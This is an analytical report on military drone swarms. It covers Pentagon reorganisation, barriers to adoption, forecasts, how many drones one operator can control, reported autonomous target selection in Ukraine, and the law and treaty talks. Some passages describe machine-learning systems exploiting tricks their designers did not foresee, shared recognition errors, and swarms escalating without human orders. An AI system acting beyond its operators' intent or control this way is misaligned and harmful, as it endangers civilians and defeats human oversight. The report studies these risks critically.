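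Responsibility for this work keeps shifting between Pentagon organisations. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy to enable drone tech*, reports that DAWG has become Joint Task Force-Autonomous Warfare. Task Force Easy, which began under DAWG, now leads work on Project Swarm Forge, the Pentagon's effort to get drones to coordinate using their onboard computers. Its commander, Colonel Michael Penn, said its first priority is improving FPV and other one-way attack drones. Hegseth also wants a separate Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, but the department still needs legislation for it, as Vincent (2026) notes in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. A single command could end the divided responsibility that hurt Replicator, but each reorganisation delays work while staff and contracts are transferred.

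Britain is at an earlier stage. Its Defence Investment Plan promises "operational impact through AI-enabled swarms", but according to RUSI the British Army has only several hundred trained tactical drone operators. Tollast thinks the main obstacle is reluctance to buy drones that may soon be obsolete. He argues that this risk matters less when an army can update the software and keep the aircraft.

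### Why armies adopt slowly

Money and better software won't be enough if soldiers don't use the equipment they are given. Steckler lists seven barriers besides the technical ones: military culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, fitting new equipment into units, and the need for human approval. Culture is arguably the most important for swarms, because it affects whether an army notices failed ideas and lets better ones replace existing aircraft.

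His main example is the US Army's attempt to pair Apache attack helicopters with drones. In Iraq in 2006, a task force that combined the two raised its mission success rate from 80% to as much as 95%, according to its commander. The unit had experimented constantly and assigned whichever aircraft suited the job. When the Army returned to the idea in 2014, it chose the Shadow, an ageing surveillance drone, largely because soldiers already knew it and its manufacturer had made it compatible with the Apache. The Shadow was meant to find and mark targets for the helicopter's crew.

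The Shadow drone was a poor match for the Apache helicopter. It took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Its faulty connections added to the work of already busy helicopter crews. Some units went to war without their Shadows. Yet the Army continued the pairing until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and was still publishing papers praising it months after announcing its end. Steckler served in a squadron that the Army named its top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the project.

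The same could happen with swarms. An army could buy coordinating drones, put them under officers who want them to support existing aircraft, and reward units for reporting progress. A swarm would challenge those officers more than the Shadow did, because its main expected benefit is doing some of their work with fewer people. Steckler wants commanders to reward honest reports of failure, but this is hard to achieve when promotion depends on success.

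Industrial capacity also limits the use of swarms. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive", because American rules restrict Chinese components in weapons. The expense affects swarms more than single aircraft, since a swarm is useful only if its owner can afford to replace many lost drones. Even Ukraine, where wages are far lower, depends on Chinese parts.

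Ukraine has cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, and a soldier told Steckler that units stop using whatever fails. This approach is sensible for a $500 drone with a pilot but riskier for a swarm that chooses its own routes and timing, because a fault may appear only in an unusual formation near friendly troops. In May 2025, the Pentagon decided to cut the staff of its central testing office by nearly 74%. This may get equipment to soldiers sooner, but it leaves fewer people to check whether a swarm works before soldiers depend on it.

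Commanders may choose not to use even a well-tested system. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024, the captain of an American warship postponed an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Approval for strikes can also take longer than a small drone can fly. Helicopter pilots and other aircrew reported waiting about five minutes in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. For a quadcopter with a 20-minute battery, commanders would have to approve targets sooner, or in advance for a whole area.

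Steckler expects a major war to lower most of these barriers, as it did in Ukraine, where senior leaders at first resisted FPV drones as too low-tech. The United States has also moved quickly without a major war on its own soil. SpektreWorks, which has possibly as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for a one-way attack drone called LUCAS, and American forces were using it against Iran less than a year later. The company's engineers had worked from the Shahed, which Russia and Iran had already used in large numbers, whereas an army that wants a swarm has no proven model to copy.

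## How soon: forecasts and the arguments behind them

People have been predicting robot swarms for about two decades, long enough to check some of the predictions. Dorigo and colleagues published the most detailed timeline in 2020, conditional on progress with open problems such as design, security and reliability.

| Period | Prediction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2025 | First demonstration of swarms that learn the best collective behaviour for any given problem | Missed |
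| 2020–2030 | First civilian uses, in precision farming and in inspecting and maintaining infrastructure | Not yet, with four years left |
| 2020–2030 | Military swarms largely of drones in non-offensive support roles | Looks wrong |
| 2025–2040 | First mission to the Moon and Mars with miniature rovers, which also show that they can build on site | Not due |
| 2030–2050 | Miniature swarms deliver drugs inside rats, and experiments with people begin | Not due |

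The first prediction failed because it covered "any given problem". Robots have learned particular group behaviours, such as carrying a load together, but nobody has shown a swarm that can take on an arbitrary task and work out the best way to do it.

Dorigo and colleagues made a good guess that the farming and inspection industries would pay for groups of robots. One pilot can already spray fields with three drones, and one remote operator can supervise 30 inspection drones. But these drones don't coordinate among themselves, so the prediction has come true only under a loose definition of a swarm. Dorigo and colleagues also thought that only the lack of a legal framework for autonomous group flight was holding drones back, but the war in Ukraine suggests there are other obstacles. Ukrainian units at the front don't need civil aviation waivers, yet those with coordinating drones still usually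 fly three at a time.

The first reported case fits the military prediction. In May 2021 Israel used Legion-X, a system made by Elbit, to search for targets and relay information, according to the Modern War Institute's *Swarm Clouds on the Horizon*. But since 2024 the best-documented missions have been Ukrainian attacks.

A 2007 study predicted that nobody could reliably control more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomous systems. RUSI says that 100 drones are possible today, and one person directed 130 real robots in DARPA's OFFSET programme. The predicted limit was far too low for what is technically possible, but it is closer to combat use so far, where a three-person crew using Swarmer's software has flown at most eight drones.

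In autumn 2021, forecasters answering the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* (2021) gave a 0% chance that the US military would acknowledge, within a year, using such a drone to identify and attack a person. As far as is publicly known, the forecast was correct, but it reveals very little about actual use because a military could use the weapon without acknowledging it.

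### What people predict now

Andrii Lebedenko, deputy commander-in-chief of Ukraine's armed forces, said that swarm projects were small but growing and that "mass deployment is possible in the coming years", according to Kyiv Post's *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?*. The forecast is so vague that almost nothing before 2030 could prove it wrong. He also speaks for an army that is short of soldiers and depends on foreign support, so he has reasons to sound hopeful.

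Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, said in the same report that swarms were in the testing phase. The date he has given is for a "war of operating systems" with Russia, which he expects between 2029 and 2031 if the fighting continues, according to Hunder (2026) in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*. Ukraine's network would combine data from the whole front and recommend decisions to everyone from small units to the high command. It could do this for thousands of piloted drones without any of them forming a swarm. Tsvok's centre develops military AI, so it also has an institutional interest in the idea.

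Alex Fink, Swarmer's US chief executive, thinks the technology is ready to adopt. Fink and Westlake urge NATO to stop treating autonomous systems as a distant prospect. They envision one operator supervising several drones that divide tasks under jamming, while a person confirms the target. Swarmer sells software for this kind of operation.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, chief executive of The Fourth Law, called the state of swarming "overstated" in January 2026, according to Steckler. He later told AFP that swarms were "totally overhyped", and compared the interest in them to obsessing over the italics button in Microsoft Word. But he wants "massively scalable full autonomy", including target selection, and his company sells guidance modules for individual drones. He and Fink mainly disagree about what armies should buy first, and each recommends what his own company makes.

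Anton Melnyk, co-founder of the defence investment firm MITS Capital, told AFP that either Ukraine and its NATO partners would achieve the technology or the enemy would. He gave no date, and his firm raises money for Ukrainian arms makers, so the warning serves its interests.

Writers outside the industry tend to be more cautious. Veselov, writing for Militarnyi, finds that neither Russia nor Ukraine has reached true swarming at scale, though both are moving towards it. An article in War on the Rocks predicts that people will still set the goals of autonomous missions over the next few years. The Decoder, drawing on a CSIS report, calls true swarms a distant goal and says that humans still make all attack decisions.

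CSIS has also published evidence that this is no longer true of Russia. Bondar (2026) concludes in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". The system is the V2U, a loitering munition (a one-way attack drone that can search for a target before it strikes).

This complicates the best-known dated forecast, which comes from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. Seventeen people had answered its May 2025 question about when a G20 country would first field lethal AI weapons that work without any human involvement. Their median date was May 2031, with a quarter of the probability before late April 2029 and a quarter after July 2037. Russia is a G20 country, and the V2U's first known combat use was in February 2025, three months before the question opened. If Bondar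 is right, the event had probably already happened. Ukraine's military intelligence didn't publish its account of the drone until that June, so early forecasters may not have known about it. The question also doesn't require a swarm; a single autonomous drone would count.

On the play-money site Manifold, the question *Will autonomous drone swarms kill over a thousand soldiers* stood at 42% in September 2025, with the end of the war in Ukraine as its deadline. A swarm must have at least five rotor-driven drones acting together to count, which excludes Swarmer's usual group of three. The market had few traders, and nobody could settle the bet unless an army revealed how its drones coordinated.

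Wombat's Metaculus question, *Will "slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict*, is about whether this will happen by 2035. "Slaughterbots" are the small autonomous killer drones in a 2017 campaign film. The forecast was 68% in an earlier version of the page and 80% in October 2025. It may reflect fear of cheap autonomous weapons more than any view about swarm coordination.

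### Why swarms could spread soon

Computers suitable for robot swarms are already on sale. RUSI reports that Nvidia's latest chips for such machines can process almost ten times as much data as the 2015 model that the Perdix drones carried. Sanctions have not kept such parts from Russia. Bondar identified 705 AI-related components in Russian unmanned systems, most of them ordinary commercial electronics. More than half of the 705 came from companies headquartered in the United States.

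Software is expensive to write, but copying it costs almost nothing. Operation Spiderweb, for example, relied on open-source autopilots. Swarmer also has competitors, including Auterion's Nemyx and Helsing's Altra, so an army doesn't have to write its software from scratch or depend on one supplier. It would still have to adapt and retest the software for its own drones, because performance usually falls when control software is moved to a different machine.

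The war lets developers find faults quickly. Ukraine shares battlefield data with allied countries through the Brave1 Dataroom project. Tsvok told Reuters that Ukraine is "the place where you can understand whether your system works". Bondar describes a similar process in Russia, where volunteers and civilian engineers build drones in garages and the state pays to mass-produce the ones that succeed in combat. Private drone schools teach soldiers to use the new models and report problems to the engineers.

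Jamming gives both armies a reason to remove the pilot's radio link. According to Bondar, Ukrainian specialists who examined V2U drones found no parts that would let an operator control them, but found a computer powerful enough to recognise objects. The drones have flown through jamming, selected targets and apparently used visual markings to coordinate, which doesn't require a radio link between them.

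The evidence that Russia's V2U drone can fly autonomously is stronger than the evidence that it can operate in a swarm. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) said only that the drone "may have a swarm capability". Much of the information comes from Ukraine, which is fighting Russia. Markings could help drones follow a leader or avoid collisions without helping them divide up targets. Bondar reports that Russia has kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties, so its use in combat doesn't prove that it chooses targets reliably.

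A shortage of people is another reason to expect swarms soon. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a Ukrainian front line that machines increasingly hold. The Decoder reports that President Zelensky has announced the first capture of a Russian position without infantry, using seven different robotic systems. Lebedenko says the main purpose of swarms is to save soldiers' lives.

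It is less clear how scarce drone pilots are. RUSI says Ukraine trained 5,000 last year, while Steckler puts the number at more than 50,000 in 2025. The two figures may cover different courses or branches of the armed forces. If the larger figure is closer to the truth, Ukraine is dealing with the shortage mostly by training people. According to Bondar, Russia expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030, including those in civilian work. Neither country seems to expect swarms to replace most pilots soon.

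### Why they could take longer

Fixing one fault in an autonomous machine can create another. Steckler describes self-driving cars that developers trained on crash data to make them safer, but that learned to swerve so aggressively that they crashed more often. In a swarm, one drone's sudden swerve can force its neighbours to swerve too. Waymo still employs people to guide its cars remotely through difficult situations, even though the cars drive in familiar places and can carry bulky sensors.

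Jamming is a stronger reason to make drones autonomous than to make them swarm. An autonomous drone working alone needs no radio after launch, but most coordinating drones have to exchange messages, which an enemy can jam. Signals from friendly forces can also disrupt these messages. Steckler reports that hundreds of systems operate at once along Ukraine's front and often interfere with each other's frequencies. Drones that coordinate using visual markings avoid this problem, but only while they can see each other.

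Testing could delay deployment by years. The US Navy ordered the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012 and cleared it for operations in 2019. The THAAD missile defence system took 16 years from contract to first fielding. Cheap drones can reach the field much faster, but Steckler says that limited testing left the Switchblade unprepared for jamming in Ukraine. Long testing carries a risk too. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* reports that battlefield technology changes quickly, so a swarm tested for a year might be ready for jamming that the enemy no longer uses.

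Armies also have to fit swarms into their other operations. Catapults for medium and larger drones are scarce in Ukraine, and Steckler was told that they break after about twenty launches. At that rate, a unit that launched ten drones per mission from one catapult would need a replacement after two missions. Software engineers spend hours making their programs work on handmade drones. Commanders must also prevent collisions between drones, crewed aircraft and artillery shells.

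To their credit, Fink and Westlake also raise a problem that complicates their sales case. Autonomous drones may get no corrections once jamming begins, so they need accurate information before launch. Fink and Westlake warn that if that information is wrong, autonomy can make the consequences arrive faster. They want NATO to define how recent and well verified intelligence must be before autonomous systems act on it.

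The greatest obstacle to the adoption of swarms may be that simpler methods often work well enough. Suppose ten drones attack ten equally visible vehicles, and each drone always hits the vehicle it chooses. If they choose at random, they will hit about 6.5 different vehicles on average, because some will pick the same one. Drones that divide the targets among themselves can hit all ten, but so can drones that don't communicate if a person assigns their targets before launch. An attacker could also send 22 uncoordinated drones and hit about nine vehicles on average. At $500 each, the extra twelve drones would cost $6,000.

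Coordination is more useful when the target vehicles are moving, when the drones have to find them first, or when each drone is expensive. Even then, a swarm competes with fibre-optic drones, which pilots can already fly despite jamming. Steckler reports that Ukraine is using a growing number of these fibre-optic drones.

### Would a major war change the timetable?

Steckler argues that a total war with an equally strong opponent would remove most of the barriers facing the American military. Congress would probably approve budgets quickly, officials would simplify purchasing, and commanders who resisted new weapons would change their minds or lose battles. But the United States would still lack rare earth minerals, batteries and older types of chip, and wages would still be high. More money might not solve the hardest technical problems either.

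Ukraine partly tests this argument. More than four years of full-scale war have sped up approvals there, overcome resistance to cheap drones and raised production to hundreds of thousands a month. Yet Ukraine still depends on Chinese parts, and its best-documented swarms remain very small. If institutions had been the main obstacle, those swarms should have grown much larger by now. This supports Steckler's view and suggests that the barriers the war has not removed are especially important for swarms.

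The comparison is imperfect because the United States could spend far more on research than Ukraine can, and might solve problems that Ukrainian companies haven't. But an army fighting for survival has to favour weapons that already work. Steckler expects the pattern in Ukraine to continue, with pilot-operated drones vastly outnumbering semi-autonomous ones. A major war could therefore increase the number of drones quickly while diverting engineers from work on swarms.

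Earlier aircraft deployments also give reasons to doubt a sudden change. The United States rushed B-29 bombers into production during the Second World War and lost more of them to engine problems than to enemy fire. In May 2023 it agreed to send Ukraine F-16 fighters, a proven aircraft with established training, but the first arrived in August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months to fly them consistently.

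### Four milestones

A single date for the arrival of swarms would lump together several achievements. An army could have one operator directing ten drones years before it trusted a group of drones to choose its own targets, and either could happen while civilian swarms were still experimental.

| Milestone | Evidence so far | What would show that it has become routine |
|---|---|---|
| One operator directs ten drones | Achieved in trials: OFFSET used 130 real robots. In combat, a three-person Swarmer crew has flown up to eight drones. | Units report regular combat missions with at least ten drones per operator |
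| Drones coordinate without a central controller under jamming | Partly achieved: Ukrainian units usually fly three coordinating drones. Bondar reports that V2U groups use visual markings. | Independent results from repeated missions, including how often coordination fails |
| A swarm chooses its targets | Unclear: Bondar reports that V2U drones select targets, but not that a group divides them. Fink says that people choose targets for Swarmer's drones. | Evidence that the group itself selected and shared out targets that no person had approved individually |
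| Civilians use swarms routinely | Not achieved for decentralised swarms. Centrally controlled fleets and several drones under one operator are already in commercial use. | Customers pay for regular work by robots that coordinate among themselves |

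## How one person can control many robots, and what the law requires

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise effectively. It depends on how long a robot works acceptably unattended, its neglect time (NT), and on how long the operator needs to check it and give it new instructions, the interaction time (IT):

*N* = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a drone can search a field for 60 seconds before it needs help, and each interaction takes 15 seconds. The operator can attend to four other drones in that minute, so *N* is 5. With a sixth drone, each one would wait 15 seconds for help in every round. If gusts and poor light cut the 60 seconds to 30, *N* falls to 3. An inspection drone on a fenced site may run for many minutes without help, which is probably why one remote operator can supervise 30 of them.

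The formula uses averages and assumes that robots need help one at a time. During the Melbourne light show, the ground computer lost contact with almost 400 drones in 20 seconds, and no pilot could have dealt with them one at a time.

Robots that work together can be harder to supervise than robots that work separately. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two vehicles pushing the corners of a box. The operator has to keep switching between them to keep the box straight, so the operator's work can grow faster than the number of robots. If the vehicles can straighten the box themselves, the operator only has to choose where it should go.

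Commanding whole groups saves far more of the operator's time. Suppose an operator orders ten drones to search a street and software divides the street among them. If the order still takes 15 seconds and the group then runs unattended for 60, one person can handle five groups, or 50 drones. A group will probably need help sooner than a single drone, because any of its members can get into trouble. But even if the group can run unattended for only 30 seconds, the operator can handle three groups, or 30 drones, six times as many as with individual control.

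An operator who must approve each target separately can quickly fall behind. Ten seconds is not long to decide whether a vehicle is a tank or a tractor and to check for people nearby. Even at that pace, if eight drones each send a request in the same minute, the operator needs 80 seconds to answer them. Delays occur even when the operator has enough time to answer every request. Five requests per minute take 50 seconds to answer, but if they arrive at random, they wait an average of 25 seconds before the operator starts on them. A truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 350 metres in that time.

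The operator can shorten the queue by reviewing each request less carefully. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, calls the idea of keeping a human in the loop "a nonsensical argument". His reason is that operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the AI. His claim seems too strong for an operator who has a minute to consider one request, but plausible for an operator who has eight requests to consider.

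### What operators managed in OFFSET

The largest field tests of one person directing many robots took place in DARPA's OFFSET programme. Northrop Grumman, one of the contractors, tested its system at five military ranges with more than 250 small flying and driving robots. In the last exercise, in November 2021, Taranta and colleagues had one user control 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. Raytheon BBN, the other main contractor, reported 130 real robots. Around 2015, two people together had controlled 50 aircraft, so the number of vehicles per person rose about sevenfold in about six years.

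The user chose tactics with gestures rather than directing the 174 vehicles individually, and software turned each tactic into simpler actions for the robots. Under the fan-out formula, individual control in 15-second interactions would require each vehicle to work unattended for about 43 minutes, longer than many small quadcopters can fly. Giving each vehicle just three seconds of attention would have taken almost nine minutes, so the user could not have followed what every one was doing.

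Workload is a better measure of whether one person can keep controlling many robots. Raytheon BBN's team estimated that its commander's workload often crossed the threshold for overload during the final exercise, although the commander completed the missions. This shows that a specialist can do the job, but not that an ordinary soldier could do it after a night without sleep. The missions were also mock ones, so no one had to decide whether to kill a real person. In combat, Swarmer's crews have flown far smaller groups.

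### What people decide, and what happens when the link fails

The number of robots per operator is a poor measure of human control unless we also know what the operator decides. The operator may choose the area, the type of target, the individual target and the timing of an attack, and may be able to abort it. Losing the radio link affects each of these forms of control differently.

| Decision | Example | After the link fails |
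|---|---|---|
| Area | Search these two square kilometres | The boundary still applies, but only if the drone knows where it is |
| Type of target | Attack tanks but not trucks | Software keeps applying the instruction, and nobody can correct its mistakes |
| Individual target | Attack this tank | The drone can finish an attack on a target already chosen, but nobody can choose a new one |
| Timing | Stop searching after 20 minutes | Preset limits still apply, but nobody can delay a strike while a bus passes |
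| Abort | Break off the attack | The order cannot arrive, so only a rule set before launch can stop the drone |

The boundary can fail if a drone miscalculates its position. An enemy who jams the control link may also jam satellite positioning, leaving the drone to rely on its inertial sensor. If that sensor is slightly faulty, the drone can be almost two kilometres off after ten minutes. It could then attack a village outside the permitted area while its software still places it inside.

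Designers also have to decide what a drone does when it loses its link to the operator. If it always turns back, the enemy can stop an attack with a jammer, so armies have a strong reason to let it continue. Terminal guidance lets it continue only against a target a person has already chosen. If the drone may also pick a new target, the person who launched it has in effect approved an attack on anything in the area that the software might recognise as a target.

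Some robots in a group may lose the link to the operator while others keep it. If six of ten drones receive an order to abort, a mesh network may let them relay it to the other four. Without relaying, those four will keep attacking. In Raytheon BBN's OFFSET system, the robots communicated through fixed access points, so two neighbouring robots could lose touch with each other if either was out of contact with an access point. Northrop Grumman used a mesh network.

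Alex Fink, Swarmer's US chief executive, told AFP about two ways to use the company's system, Kyiv Post reports. Either the drones fly to an area by themselves and pilots take over for the attack, or operators select targets and the drones carry out the strikes. In both cases, a person picks the individual target. This is hard to reconcile with the published account of a night attack in which one drone identified the target, unless the operator then confirmed it or some units use the software differently.

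### Drones reported to have chosen targets

The Swedish test of January 2026 is the clearest public demonstration of software choosing a target, and it involved only one drone. The BAE Systems drone, running software from the company Scaleout, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. According to InternetUA, people set the mission's limits and pressed the start button. A standby pilot did not have to intervene, and the link to the drone stayed up throughout.

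The test therefore shows that a small drone can carry out the whole sequence, but it does not show how well the drone would do so after losing contact or among civilian vehicles. The basic idea dates back to at least the 1990s, when Israel's Harpy, which finds and attacks radar transmitters by itself, entered service. The Harpy's targets give off a distinctive signal, but a drone that relies on a camera has to distinguish military vehicles from others that may look much like them.

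Reports from Ukraine describe the same kind of choice in combat, but the evidence is weaker. In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a test near Bakhmut two years earlier. He said ten quadcopters flew towards Russian positions, programmed to attack whatever they found in a set area, with no link to an operator. People later flew other drones over the area and found that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, notes that his statements are the only evidence, and Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) qualifies the account with "if true".

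Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, calls the ten drones a swarm. These accounts don't describe the drones exchanging information or dividing up targets, so the ten may have been a salvo in which each drone selected its target independently.

There is more physical evidence about a Russian attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. A small winged Molniya drone heading for a petrol station hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the drone was flying in a group of about six, none transmitting radio signals. Investigators found cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin computers in the drones, but no antennas to communicate with an operator. Because the data were not encrypted, they could examine the stored images of the terrain and the code for recognising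 targets.

Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programmed each drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and that software then picked out an object there, such as a propane tank. The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was flying the drone, but a drone without an antenna could fly to fixed coordinates without choosing a target. The main evidence that the drone chose its own target is therefore the recognition code, which Ukrainian officials described. New York Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the Nvidia chips the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with AI, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026).

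Yildirim (2026), in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, reports that the drone crashed before it reached the tanks. The immediate failure was therefore in navigation, and the deaths do not show that the software mistook people for a target. A pilot watching the video might have avoided the wall, or might have lost the video feed and hit it anyway. The six drones kept radio silence, so they could not have coordinated by radio, though they could have followed each other by sight.

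Ukraine's position is unsettled. UNITED24 Media reports that defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages. It also reports that the country has no official policy on autonomous weapons that use AI. According to Meduza, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

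### Losing control without an attacker

People can lose control of a group of robots even when no enemy interferes. The best-documented cases are the cloakroom robots that kept entering the zone by the fire exit and the show drones that pilots in Melbourne and Orlando could not safely stop. Only the cloakroom robots showed unexpected emergent behaviour, because the show drones followed centrally planned routes. No public report appears to describe an armed swarm behaving in a way its operators didn't intend, but few armed swarms have flown in combat and armies seldom publicise such failures.

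Castellanos-Jankiewicz warns that machine-learning systems can find and exploit opportunities their designers did not foresee. He cites an experiment in which simulated characters learned to play hide-and-seek over millions of games and discovered tricks the researchers had not expected. A drone whose software stops learning before launch can't develop a new strategy this way in flight. But it can still meet conditions its training didn't cover, and the other drones in its group will react to whatever it does.

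An error that several drones share is a more immediate danger. Suppose a recognition program mistakes a tractor for a military truck 5% of the time. If three drones made independent mistakes, all three would be wrong about the same tractor only once in 8,000 cases. But if they run the same program and see the tractor from a similar angle, all three may be wrong in almost one case in 20. An operator who treats their agreement as confirmation will be far too confident. Sharing detections can make this worse, since one drone's mistake may bring in nine others that never examined the vehicle. Nobody has published a case of this happening in combat.

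Rapid escalation between opposing swarms is still conjecture, but a hypothetical case shows how it could happen. Two countries patrol a border with drones, and each has a rule to send two drones towards every one that approaches. A gust blows one drone off course towards the other side, which sends two. The first side responds with four, and the next responses are 8, 16 and 32. After five responses, 63 drones are converging, although nobody has ordered an attack. If each response takes five seconds, this happens in 25 seconds, and an operator who needs ten seconds per decision can intervene only twice.

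Taranta and colleagues report that two research swarms have fought mock battles for air dominance, but those battles are poor evidence of what would happen between two armies that don't know each other's rules. The danger of escalation is probably greatest in a tense peace, because in an open war the two sides are already attacking each other. A cap on how many drones may respond without a person's approval would stop the escalation in this example, but it would also give an advantage to an enemy who attacked with more drones.

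### What existing law requires

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to swarms as it does to other weapons. Attackers may aim only at military targets. They must not launch an attack they expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, including verifying targets and calling off an attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

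These duties fall on people and states, so compliance depends largely on what a commander can know before launch and change afterwards. Ten drones searching for tanks in an empty desert might meet all the requirements without a radio link. The same drones might fail to meet them in a farming district, where tractors use the roads and nobody could call off the attack if a family stopped beside a target. Many states must also check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they use it, which is difficult for a swarm because nobody can test every situation its members might create together.

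Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the law treats each attack as the result of one decision, while a swarm's decisions emerge from many connected machines. He adds that international criminal law requires intent, so a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if drones that nobody can observe kill someone in a way that was unforeseeable. Supporters of the existing rules reply that whoever deploys a weapon remains responsible for its effects and for the precautions taken beforehand.

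The first part of his argument seems weaker than the second. An artillery commander does not decide where each fragment lands, yet lawyers can treat a barrage as one attack. The main difference is that shells usually land near where the crew aimed them, while a swarm may strike anything matching a description across several square kilometres. If a commander can't predict the results well enough to judge the likely harm to civilians, launching the swarm may itself breach the duty to take precautions. But carelessness is much harder to punish as a war crime than a deliberate attack on civilians. The state can still be responsible for the violation, though this may not help the victims much if the state denies that one occurred.

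Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators in the Zaporizhzhia case selected "a target category, not a victim". But if the investigators are right, the operators also selected a petrol station in a city, where civilians were likely to be. Investigators can assess that decision without knowing exactly how the software picked out a tank. He also argues that nobody can verify what a jammed drone detected, even afterwards. That is often true of a weapon that destroys itself, but in this case investigators recovered images and code from drones that had failed to explode.

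American policy adds some requirements but doesn't demand that a person approve every target. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, in its January 2023 version, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its operators intended, it must end the attack or obtain further instructions. A drone that has lost its link can't obtain instructions, so it would have to end the attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The appropriate level of human judgment depends on the weapon and its use, so one order covering a whole swarm could satisfy the directive in some circumstances.

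### The Geneva review conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than ten years. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair said in a United Nations transcript. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted more than 70 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Of these, 66 belonged to the convention, just over half of its 128 members.

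The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision that a majority supports. The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the draft still proposed at about two in the morning to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

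The experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after the drafting whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to the legal news site Jurist.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. They and their supporters argue that governments did not write the existing laws of war with automated targeting in mind. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants binding rules, including a ban on unpredictable systems, and said it regretted the outcome.

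The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and that the talks must also respect states' defence interests. Both countries are developing such weapons, so they have an interest in avoiding limits, though that does not make their legal argument wrong. Some experts also consider AI weapons that operate without human involvement safer, according to El País's *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026). Software might hit a chosen vehicle more accurately than a tired pilot, but a person could still choose the vehicle.

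Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". That description is defensible because the experts now have a mandate to work on an instrument, but the consensus rule will still let Russia or the United States block a binding one in 2028. Løvold concludes that supporters will have to pursue binding rules elsewhere. States did this with landmines and cluster munitions, but neither Russia nor the United States joined those treaties.

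### Whether the proposed rules fit a swarm

The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, December 2025), the experts' draft, describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of technology and at least one weapon, able to find, choose and attack a target without intervention. Suppose one drone detects a vehicle, a second selects it from several possible targets and a third attacks it. The word "combination" allows the definition to cover the group, even though no single drone did all three.

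Whether it does so in practice depends on how governments interpret "integrated" and "intervention". Ten drones probably count as one system if they constantly exchange data, and as ten if they are launched as a salvo. It is less clear how to count drones that coordinate only by watching each other. Governments could also argue that drawing a search area counts as intervention, which would exclude many of the weapons that worry supporters of a treaty. In 2025, Austria warned that a poor definition adopted for the sake of consensus could damage the discussions for decades, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The United States replied that the group could achieve both quality and consensus.

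Limits on individual drones may not restrain a group. If a rule confined each drone to five square kilometres and one strike, ten drones in neighbouring areas could still search 50 square kilometres and make ten strikes under a single order. Rules for swarms would need to limit the total area, duration and number of strikes for the group. They would also have to specify what happens when the group splits, since two halves that can't communicate can't track their combined total.

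The draft discussed in March 2026 stated that responsibility cannot pass to machines and referred to a human chain of command, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). This is easy to apply when one commander launches one group. But if drones from two units join in flight and jointly select a target, each commander may have authorised only part of what the group does. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also notes that the draft assigns no responsibility to the companies that build these systems, although their software may determine how the drones in a swarm divide targets among themselves.

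## False signals and dishonest robots inside a swarm

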